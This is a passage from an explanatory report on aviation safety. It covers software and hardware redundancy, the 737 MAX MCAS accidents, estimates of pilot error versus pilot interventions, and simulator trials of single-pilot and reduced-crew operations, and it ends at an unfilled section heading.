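The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact mathematics but not always with a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with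 the most experience of real-time systems also shared several faults with others.

Using several programs would still have improved reliability, but much less than if their failures had been independent. An average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. A calculation from the published counts shows that if three of the 27 programs were picked at random, at least two would fail together on about 37 cases, compared with about one if failures were independent. Three programs and a vote would therefore have been at least 19 times as reliable as one average program, whereas independence would have made them more than 600 times as reliable.

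The experiment used one small problem, programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show the method to be useless, but they advised against using it where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The experiment still showed that programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, which is enough to rule out simply multiplying the failure rates.

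Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, so interest in the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people trying it again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Versions from the same language model might well share mistakes too, so they still need to be tested for independence.

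### Qantas Flight 72 and the Newark outages

A system with several working computers can also act on bad data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped, and a few minutes later it dropped again. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. Australian investigators found that at least 119 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed.

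The A330 has three units that supply its computers with air data, including the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. One of the three units had begun to send short bursts of false values. The flight control computers compared values from all three units and ignored brief false readings by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false reading was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it. They then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

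The aircraft had three primary flight control computers, but they all used the same method, so the spare computers gave no protection against a flaw in it. A computer using a different method might have provided that protection. The designers had planned for a false reading and for the loss of a whole unit, but not for false readings with that particular spacing.

Redundancy on the ground can fail more simply, when the backup does not take over. On 28 April 2025 the controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft to and from Newark airport, near New York, lost radar and radio contact for about 90 seconds. The FAA had moved this work from Long Island to Philadelphia the year before, but the radar data still travelled over telecommunications lines from New York. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the main line had failed and the backup had not come on. On 9 May the radar screens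 went dark again for about 90 seconds. The FAA promised new fibre lines and another backup system.

A backup line is useful only if the switch to it works, so engineers have to test the switch too. The aircraft still had some protection, because airliners' collision-avoidance systems don't need ground radar and the same telecommunications failure could not disable them. These systems are a last resort, though, and cannot organise the traffic into a busy airport.

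### Whether redundancy can add risk or hide it

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra backups can make a system less safe. He wrote mainly about guards at nuclear sites, but his reasons apply to other systems too. An added component can damage the others. In 1966, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the fuel. People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking, and an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks.

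The crash of United Airlines Flight 232 resembles the reactor accident, because the debris that disabled all three hydraulic systems came from the third engine, which was itself a safeguard against losing another engine. Even a small risk of such damage can outweigh the benefit of a spare. In the illustrative calculation, adding a third channel to two independent ones can prevent at most one double failure in 100 million hours. If the third channel has even a one-in-a-million chance per hour of starting a fire that destroys the other two, the aircraft is less safe with it.

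Sagan's argument implies that a designer should count the new ways to fail that a backup adds, along with the old ones it removes. It does not imply that redundancy usually does harm, and most airliners could not meet the rules without redundancy. The effects on people's behaviour are harder to count than the mechanical ones. They may apply to two pilots who check each other, but their strength in a cockpit cannot be judged from a theory about guards.

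The sociologist John Downer's *When Failure Is an Option* (2009) focuses on how redundancy affects the evidence for safety. Regulators cannot observe a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but redundancy lets them multiply the much higher rates they can observe in each channel to get a number small enough to satisfy the rule. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently, and nobody can measure independence with that precision. Downer argues that the calculation can therefore hide uncertainty about the system's true failure rate.

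The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli likewise argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish such extreme reliability for software, whether it is a single program or several versions that vote. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million test cases represented about 20 years of operation. A billion hours is nearly 6,000 times as long.

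The FAA can fairly reply that it does not accept multiplied failure probabilities on their own, and that it also asks for engineering judgment, separation between channels, and careful checking of how manufacturers develop software. The good safety record of airliners is evidence that the whole process works, including the changes regulators and manufacturers make after accidents. It is much weaker evidence for any one calculation about a new design, which has no record yet.

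### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down, and Boeing relied on the pilots to stop it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) draws on the preliminary accident reports to describe the two accidents and examines Boeing's reasoning for judging the design acceptable.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if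 the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and moved the stabiliser again.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Major failures are allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures. The rating therefore allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

The rating depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" to correct it. The FAA guidance behind this assumption used the same words but did not specify a time in seconds. If the movement continued, the pilots were to follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off its electric motor with two switches. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor,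 so the pilots did not face the other alarms that such a fault sets off.

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook for the whole flight, warning of a stall. Alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, the captain used the cut-off switches to stop the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

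On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew faced the same fault. Over about six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a bad sensor reading, with instructions for pilots to use the cut-off switches and leave the motor off. On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right's. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set too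 far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim commands, which suggests someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup for the sensor, but they were not independent of it. The same false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts, just when the crew had to work out which procedure to follow. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed across all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them. In a statement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced several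 alarms at once.

By a rough calculation, Boeing needed pilots to respond correctly almost every time. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and is fatal whenever the crew mishandles it, crews must handle it correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 to keep fatal outcomes to one in a billion hours. One of the three crews on these flights succeeded. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, and two of them are known because they crashed. But Boeing had never tested whether pilots would succeed nearly every time with all the alarms sounding, so it had no evidence that they would.

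Both final accident reports found that MCAS played a central role. Indonesian investigators reported in October 2019 that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor before mechanics installed it. They also criticised the airline for reporting the fault poorly after the earlier flight. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and the false sensor data in their final report of December 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

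Better training might have saved either flight, and the first Lion Air crew showed that recovery was possible. Still, a design that relies on two pilots to respond correctly and promptly to one bad sensor uses them poorly, particularly when the manufacturer has not told them about the system.

The *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, an inquiry by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA approved the design. It reported in October 2019 that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS over several documents and that the FAA had not fully understood the system. Boeing had given MCAS more power during development, partly to make it work at low speeds. According to the NTSB, Boeing reassessed the hazard after the low-speed change in 2016 and left the rating at "major".

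Boeing redesigned the system to compare the two sensors and switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off is enough because, as with the A310's flaps, the aircraft can land safely without it. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and its movement of the stabiliser is limited so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

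The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. For the MAX and other airliners, it asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alarm that might accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond to it quickly. It also asked for better ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alarms sound together.

Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers that rely on pilots to respond to a problem should verify that crews will recognise it and can be expected to act in time, and should consider what happens if they do not. They should not use the crew's response as a substitute for sound design. However, the FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so a safety assessment can contain a failure rate for every sensor but none for the pilots. If the warning is recognisable and the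 workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

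## How often pilots cause accidents and how often they prevent them

Safety assessments contain no failure rate for pilots, but people often say that human error causes about 80 percent of accidents. That statistic leaves out the flights on which pilots prevented an accident, so it doesn't show that flying would be safer without them. Uber reasoned that way in 2016, when it was planning a network of flying taxis. It called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

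### Where the percentage comes from

Published estimates of how often pilots cause accidents measure different things. AIN's *The New Era of Aviation Safety* (2021) attributes the figure of 80 percent to a Boeing study. NASA slides titled *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* give 70 to 80 percent for civil and military accidents combined, citing a 2001 publication by Wiegmann and Shappell. FAA slides from 2013 list pilot error as a primary factor in 66 to 75 percent of all accidents. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that the crew was a causal factor in over 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, the category closest to airline flying.

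"Human error" is broader than "pilot error" because it can include mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers. Most accidents have more than one cause, so an accident counted in the 80 percent may also have involved a mechanical failure.

Researchers usually estimate how often pilots cause accidents by sorting investigators' reports into categories. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008), for example, uses NTSB reports on 558 mishaps at US airlines. The result depends on how far back the investigators looked for causes. The NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) points out that investigators sometimes stop looking when they run out of resources. Researchers could classify the 737 MAX crashes as human error because of how the crews responded, although the pilots were also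 the only protection against the faulty sensor.

The pilots' share of accidents can also rise without pilots getting any worse. Suppose a fleet has 50 accidents from pilot error and 50 from equipment failures, and better engines then prevent 40 of the equipment accidents. The share caused by pilot error rises from 50 to 83 percent, even though pilot error still causes 50 accidents.

### The flights missing from the record

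The main problem is that accident investigators study the aircraft that were lost and seldom examine those that got home. Holbrook and colleagues explain this with a story from the Second World War, when Allied planners had the opposite gap in their data. The planners intended to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so the armour should go there.

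Suppose 1,000 flights have a failure that will cause a crash unless the crew respond correctly. The crews save 992 of them and lose eight, and two other aircraft crash for reasons no crew could have influenced. Human error then accounts for eight of the ten accidents, or 80 percent, even though the crews succeeded 99.2 percent of the time. If only 16 flights had the failure and the crews saved half of them, the accident record would be the same.

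Accident records also leave out the crashes that automation prevented, such as when a crew climbed in response to a terrain warning. They therefore understate how much both pilots and automation contribute to safety.

### Looking for prevention in normal flights

The largest attempt to fill this gap is PARC/CAST (2013), the report of a working group formed by an FAA advisory committee and a joint government and industry safety team. The group's co-chairs came from the FAA, ALPA and the US airlines' association. The group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports. It also obtained data from 9,155 normal flights around the world on which trained observers had recorded problems and how the crews dealt with them.

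Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight management system. Crews faced threats from bad weather on almost 60 percent of flights and from aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

The 20 percent, which ALPA also cites, includes known defects that affect how the crew operate the aircraft but do not legally prevent it from taking off. Malfunctions were a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents, which fits the idea that crews usually cope with them. But the two percentages are not really comparable, because the group selected accidents that involved control of the flight path, and investigators mention a malfunction mainly when it contributed to the crash. Over 60 percent of the accidents involved an error in flying the aircraft by hand.

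A safe outcome does not always mean that the pilots did well, either. An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high close to the ground. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such approaches, but in the observers' data crews abandoned only 3 percent of them. They landed safely from the other 97 percent, though they exceeded some limit in about a tenth of those landings, for instance by touching down slightly long. It is hard to tell how many of these landings were skilful recoveries and how many were risks that happened to turn out well. Holbrook and colleagues warn against judging pilots' actions by the outcome alone.

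Their own study looked for preventive actions that leave no trace in accident or incident reports. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe an unexpected event during routine flying. They also searched flight recordings and found cases where a pilot had changed the selected speed or slowed the descent early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Pilots rarely report these actions because they consider adapting to small disturbances part of the job.

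Holbrook and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4 percent stayed within 300 feet of the published altitudes and one mile of the published route during arrival. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms and some may have been imprecise, but the flight tracks don't show the reasons. Holbrook and colleagues established that researchers can find preventive actions in existing data, but did not estimate how many accidents those actions prevented.

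### The estimate of 157,000 interventions

The best-known number on the pilots' side comes from the same NASA research. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team wrote that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributes. The team called this a "thought exercise". It used worldwide figures for jets from 2007 to 2016, which included 244 million departures and 388 accidents:

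388 accidents × 80 percent = about 310 accidents involving human error

244 million flights × 20 percent = 48.8 million flights with a malfunction

48.8 million ÷ 310 = about 157,000

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares 310 accidents with 48.8 million flights on which something was wrong with the aircraft, and most of those flights would not have crashed. Often a backup had already taken over, or the crew followed a checklist that a computer could also have followed. Measuring what pilots add would require counting only the malfunctions that would have led to an accident if automation had handled them alone.

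Nobody knows what fraction that is. The table applies the NASA team's figures to several possible values.

| Malfunctions in which only the pilots prevented an accident | Accidents prevented per human-error accident | Accidents prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 157,000 | 4.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 | 4,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 49 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 | 31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.16 | 5 |

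On these figures, pilots prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to if they save about 31 flights a year worldwide that automation would have lost. That is far fewer than 157,000, but pilots may well save more than 31. The threshold for keeping pilots should be lower, because removing them might not prevent all 310 accidents, some of which involved errors by other people, and the new automation could cause accidents itself.

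BALPA, the British pilots' union, argues that the real number of interventions is higher than 157,000 because the estimate counts only malfunctions. Pilots do also deal with weather, traffic and other people's mistakes. But PARC/CAST's list of the ways pilots reduce risk also includes correcting their own errors. An aircraft without pilots would not need those corrections, so a wider count would have to exclude them.

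Some malfunctions clearly belong in the narrower count because they disable the automation. Etherington and colleagues simulated the loss of both engine-driven generators on a Boeing 737-800 whose auxiliary generator was already out of service. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all stopped working, and the battery could power the remaining instruments for only about 30 minutes. Eighteen crews faced this failure, two-thirds of them with one pilot missing for at least part of the emergency. All of them landed, but one did so at 200 knots without flaps, two ran off the side of the runway before steering back onto it, and none managed the cabin pressure effectively. On its own, the aircraft's automation would have lost every flight. However, that is partly because of what the battery was designed to power, and a manufacturer designing for fewer pilots could choose differently.

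### What two crews did

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study sponsored by the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome, rather than counting interventions. They used a framework that divides human performance into three levels. Skill-based performance means practised actions that need little conscious thought, such as holding a steady descent by hand. Rule-based performance means recognising a situation and applying the procedure for it. Knowledge-based performance means working out a solution when no procedure fits. The researchers concluded that pilots are especially valuable when they adapt a procedure to circumstances its writers did not expect, or have to find a solution by trial and error.

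US Airways Flight 1549 required all three levels within a few minutes. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took control from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, who began the checklist for restarting the engines. The checklist was designed for engine failure at high altitude, where pilots have far more time, and Skiles completed only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity, well before the checklist called for it. This kept the flight controls fully powered. About three and a half minutes after the bird strike, he landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

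Sullenberger needed practised skill to glide and land the plane, but he had to use his own judgment to choose the Hudson River, because no checklist covered that decision. The NTSB concluded that ditching offered the best chance of a survivable accident. In its simulator tests, some pilots who immediately turned back for an airport reached a runway, but one who first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide, crashed.

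The A320's automation could not choose between a runway and a river or land the aircraft on water. But its envelope protection limited the angle of attack as Sullenberger raised the nose, and PARC/CAST cites the NTSB's finding that this played a positive role.

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had more time but far more procedures to follow. On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of their Airbus A380 a few minutes after it left Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of faults with a procedure for each, and the crew took about 50 minutes to go through them.

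The crew did not follow every instruction. They ignored instructions to move fuel between tanks because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. When they entered all the faults into the program that calculates landing distance, it gave no result. They removed entries that did not apply to the conditions at Singapore, and the program then calculated that the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres of runway left. Before the approach, they tested how the damaged aircraft handled. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

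Most of this was procedural work, which the monitoring system made possible by identifying the faults. But the system dealt with the faults largely one by one and could not detect that a procedure suitable for one might be dangerous given the others, so the crew had to judge which instructions to trust. As on United Flight 232, the crew also had extra help. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two check captains.

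### Selected cases and a fair comparison

These flights are famous because they ended well. Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because they ended well too, so their study can show what pilots are capable of but not how often they achieve it. Other crews have turned a manageable failure into a disaster. In 2015, one engine of TransAsia Airways Flight 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72, lost power after take-off from Taipei. A machine that left the other engine running would have done better than the crew, who shut it down by mistake. The crash killed 43 people.

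Sarter and colleagues partly answer the objection by discussing this crash and comparing five accidents in which both engines lost power. This is a better method than collecting examples of rescues, but five accidents in different circumstances are too few to establish a success rate.

The cases are also better evidence about the automation of their time than about automation in general. A computer can easily calculate which runways are within gliding distance, and a later system might have done so within seconds of the bird strike. Recognising that a damaged aircraft's data can no longer be trusted, as the Qantas crew had to, looks considerably harder to automate.

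For a fair comparison, researchers would have to define a type of failure, find every flight on which it occurred, whatever the outcome, and record what the crew did and how the flight ended. They would then simulate each flight from the moment of the failure with automation alone. They would also need to count the flights that crews put in danger, including those that automation then saved. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, likewise calls for data on behaviour that reduces safety as well as behaviour that produces it.

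Airlines already record much of the data needed to measure how often pilots prevent accidents, but researchers cannot easily combine it. Many records in the FAA's shared safety database omit the airline and the time to protect the people involved, and without those details nobody can reliably match a flight recording with the crew's report. Voluntary reports alone cannot provide a rate because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

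The number of cases also limits what researchers can conclude. If crews handled a failure 3,000 times without an accident, researchers could be about 95 percent confident that crews lose fewer than one such flight in 1,000. Common failures could supply that many cases, but losses of both engines and burst turbine discs are far too rare. For these emergencies, in which pilots may matter most, researchers would have to rely on simulators, where crews expect something to go wrong.

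## What the second pilot adds, and the tests of flying with one

The second pilot on an airliner shares the work, checks the pilot flying, and takes over if that pilot can no longer fly. Each of these jobs would need a different replacement. Equipment can take on the shared work one task at a time, as it did when it replaced radio operators and navigators. Checking helps only if the checker notices what the pilot flying has missed. Taking over requires another competent pilot or an aircraft that can land itself.

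SiPO would remove all three for the whole flight. eMCO would remove the sharing and the checking during parts of the cruise, and would delay the takeover until the other pilot had woken up and returned. In the version EASA's researchers studied, one pilot rested for up to 150 minutes at a time.

### Why two checks are not independent

The value of a second pilot as a check depends on how often that pilot catches the other's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot sets the wrong altitude once in 1,000 times. If the second pilot misses one in ten of these errors, one setting in 10,000 is wrong and goes unnoticed. If the second pilot misses half of them, it is one in 2,000.

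For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), NASA researchers Dismukes and Berman observed 60 ordinary airline flights from the cockpit's spare seat and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, about 15 per flight. Some were errors in using checklists, such as answering an item without looking at the switch. Many more were lapses in monitoring, such as a late or missing callout. The crews caught only about 18 percent of all the deviations.

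Most of these departures were minor, and a crew may have noticed some and let them pass, so the crews probably caught a larger share of dangerous errors. Even at 18 percent, they corrected two or three departures per flight, which a lone pilot would have to notice without help.

Two pilots are better than one, but not by as much as multiplying their error rates would suggest, because their errors have common causes. The same is true of redundant computers that share a program. A pilot who has run the same checklist thousands of times expects a switch to be in the right place and may see it there even when it isn't. Both pilots hear the same clearance, read the same displays and learned the same habits at the same airline. They also tend to be busy at the same moments, so monitoring is weakest when errors are most likely. A junior pilot may also notice a captain's mistake but hesitate to mention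 it.

### The 1% rule

For the takeover, aviation medicine has an explicit calculation. The "1% rule" sets the highest medical risk that an airline pilot may carry and still fly with a colleague: a 1 percent chance of incapacitation in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is roughly one in a million per hour. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion. Two more factors close the gap:

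1 in a million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion.

The factor of 1/10 is the share of flying time spent in take-off, initial climb, approach and landing, when the aircraft is near the ground and there is little time to react. The factor of 1/100 is how often the other pilot fails to save the aircraft when one pilot is incapacitated in those phases. It comes from simulator exercises in which one pilot pretended to collapse.

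Without a second pilot, the factor of 1/100 no longer applies. Neither does the factor of 1/10, unless the aircraft can land itself, because that factor depends on someone flying the aircraft home after a pilot collapses in cruise. Every incapacitation would then be fatal, and a pilot at the medical limit would crash once in a million hours. Whatever replaces the second pilot could fail in no more than one in 1,000 incapacitations if the rate is to return to one crash in a billion hours.

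Most pilots are healthier than the limit requires. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) estimates the risk of sudden and complete incapacitation by age. The lower estimates are based on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the upper ones on hospital admissions, reduced because airline pilots are healthier than average.

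| Age | Sudden, complete incapacitations per billion hours |
|---|---|
| 25–44 | 1 to 59 |
| 45–54 | 11 to 522 |
| 55–64 | 61 to 1,040 |
| 65–74 | 160 to 1,630 |

The ranges are very wide, but only the lowest figure in the table is close to one per billion, so a lone pilot of almost any age would need a backup. The upper estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64 is almost exactly the 1 percent limit.

Roelen and colleagues also cite an American study of actual cases that found up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. At that rate, 24 million two-hour jet flights a year would have about 22 incapacitations. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a tenth of that rate from the same study, apparently by mistake.

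Accidents from pilot incapacitation are rare on two-pilot aircraft, which suggests that the other pilot usually takes over successfully. The known exceptions are cases where one cause disabled both pilots, or where the pilot at the controls was the danger. On a Helios Airways flight in 2005, lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots.

### Two flights with one pilot alone

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was cruising from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board when the captain went to the toilet. While he was away, the co-pilot had a seizure and lost consciousness. According to the Spanish accident investigators, the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The co-pilot's movements had disturbed some of the controls, but the autopilot stayed on and held the aircraft steady.

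The captain came back and entered the ordinary door code several times, and a flight attendant rang the cockpit, but neither got an answer. The captain then entered an emergency code that opens the door after a delay. The co-pilot, who was visibly ill, opened it from inside before the delay ended. The captain took over and diverted to Madrid.

The automation was all the aircraft needed for those ten minutes, as manufacturers can fairly point out, but no system alerted the captain that anything was wrong. He found out because he had only gone to the toilet and soon came back. Under eMCO he might have been asleep for another two hours, and the flight would have depended on an alarm that the A321 did not have.

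On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the A320 hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately and hidden a mental illness from his employer.

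EASA then recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant stepping in when one pilot left. In 2016 it let airlines drop the practice if they had assessed the risk in other ways. eMCO would go further by planning for one pilot to be alone for hours behind a door that the pilot could lock.

A monitor that detects unconscious pilots would not have helped on Flight 9525, because the co-pilot was awake. Medical screening also offers limited protection. Roelen and colleagues write that aeromedical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Standard questionnaires don't help much, since pilots can guess the desired answers.

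### The NASA and FAA simulator study

NASA and the FAA had 18 airline crews test three crew arrangements in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Some flew with two pilots throughout. Some flew a reduced-crew arrangement, in which one pilot rested away from the controls until needed. In the single-pilot condition, one pilot did everything. The flights included normal operations and several equipment failures, among them the loss of both generators that Etherington and colleagues describe.

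Bailey, Kramer and colleagues summarised the results in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017). Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than pairs and rated both safety and their own performance significantly lower. Pilots still overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

The unions cite the workload and the ratings, and a supporter of smaller crews can cite the outcomes. But the outcomes are weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if six lone pilots all land safely, the true failure rate could be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. "Overcame" also covers some rough endings, such as the flapless landing at 200 knots after the generator failure.

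The study used a standard 737 cockpit, which Boeing designed for two pilots, so it measured what happens when one person does two people's work with today's equipment. Nobody proposes to fly passengers that way, so the results are a guide to how new equipment would have to reduce a single pilot's workload.

### The A350 trials

EASA's research project, eMCO-SiPO, ran two sets of simulator trials. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the September 2024 trials, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The A350 is a highly automated long-haul aircraft and a likely candidate for eMCO. The researchers excluded pilots who worked for manufacturers.

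The captain always took the rest, leaving the second pilot alone. The captain stayed awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar until the second pilot pressed a call button, and was back in the seat two or three minutes later. To allow for sleep inertia, the period of impaired performance just after waking, the procedure barred the captain from acting or taking part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

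One scenario was a medical emergency on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, when the aircraft was about 20 minutes from Lisbon. The cabin crew reported that a passenger was dizzy, then that he was unconscious, then that he had recovered, and finally that a doctor wanted him in a hospital as soon as possible. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon worsened until the airport closed.

Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second report, and five waited for the last one. Several said they would have waited longer on a real flight, because waking a captain unnecessarily is embarrassing and could upset the rest schedule. If an airline had used eMCO to plan a longer flight than two pilots could otherwise make, interrupting the captain's rest might even prevent them from reaching the destination.

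The workload was mostly modest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental demand was 3 while the second pilot was alone and 4 after the captain returned to duty. Pilots who called the captain early tended to have an easier time, because the captain could share the decisions and had heard some of the reports first-hand.

A pilot flying alone decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. When the captain came back, the captain at first asked controllers for a route there too. They found the error only when they went through the decision together, step by step, and they chose Faro instead. In another crew, it was the returning captain who picked Lisbon and missed the closure. The error is often rightly cited as a weakness of deciding alone, but the captains' mistakes show that a second pilot can accept or repeat it. The first crew caught it through a structured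 discussion, which needs two people.

The other scenario was harder. One hydraulic system overheated between Scotland and Iceland on a flight from Munich to San Francisco. The lone pilot had to shut down its pumps and call the captain. As the captain sat down, the other hydraulic system lost its fluid, which left the flight controls on their electrical backup.

The median rating for mental demand rose to 7.9 for the pilot alone and fell only to 6.8 when the captain was back on duty. Two pilots gave the maximum of 10, and two others gave zero. All nine shut down the correct pumps. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, noticed because this set off another warning, and reconnected it. Several pilots said the work was manageable only because the autopilot kept working, and would have been much harder in an older type such as the A330.

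In eight of the 18 runs across both scenarios, the second pilot chose an airport before the captain was back on duty. In four of those eight, the pair later chose a different one. Two of these changes weaken the evidence for the second pilot's check, because they were to London, about an hour further on, despite the aircraft warning system's advice to land as soon as possible. Those crews had apparently calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which still worked, and so ruled out every nearer runway. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose, for a larger margin, or had forgotten it.

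Captains often did not keep to the 15-minute wait. They acted early in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, for example by calculating landing distances or joining the decision. Several thought a fixed wait was unrealistic, especially for a captain, who is legally responsible for the flight. One senior first officer called the procedure "artificial" and would also have liked permission to start the diversion. These captains had only been drinking coffee before they were called, so a rule that tells a half-awake captain to wait in an emergency may not work either.

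Other results were better for eMCO than the researchers had expected. The returning captains rated their situation awareness higher than the pilots who had stayed rated theirs, with medians of about 47 and 33 out of 70 in the hydraulic scenario. Many said the A350's system pages quickly showed them what had failed. But the captains had not been asleep, and they may have rated themselves too highly because they didn't know what they had missed.

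No crew flew either scenario with two pilots on duty throughout, so the trials cannot show how eMCO compared with a normal flight. Niedermeier and Buch say that nine crews were enough to find possible problems but not to estimate how often those problems would occur.

### The A320 trials

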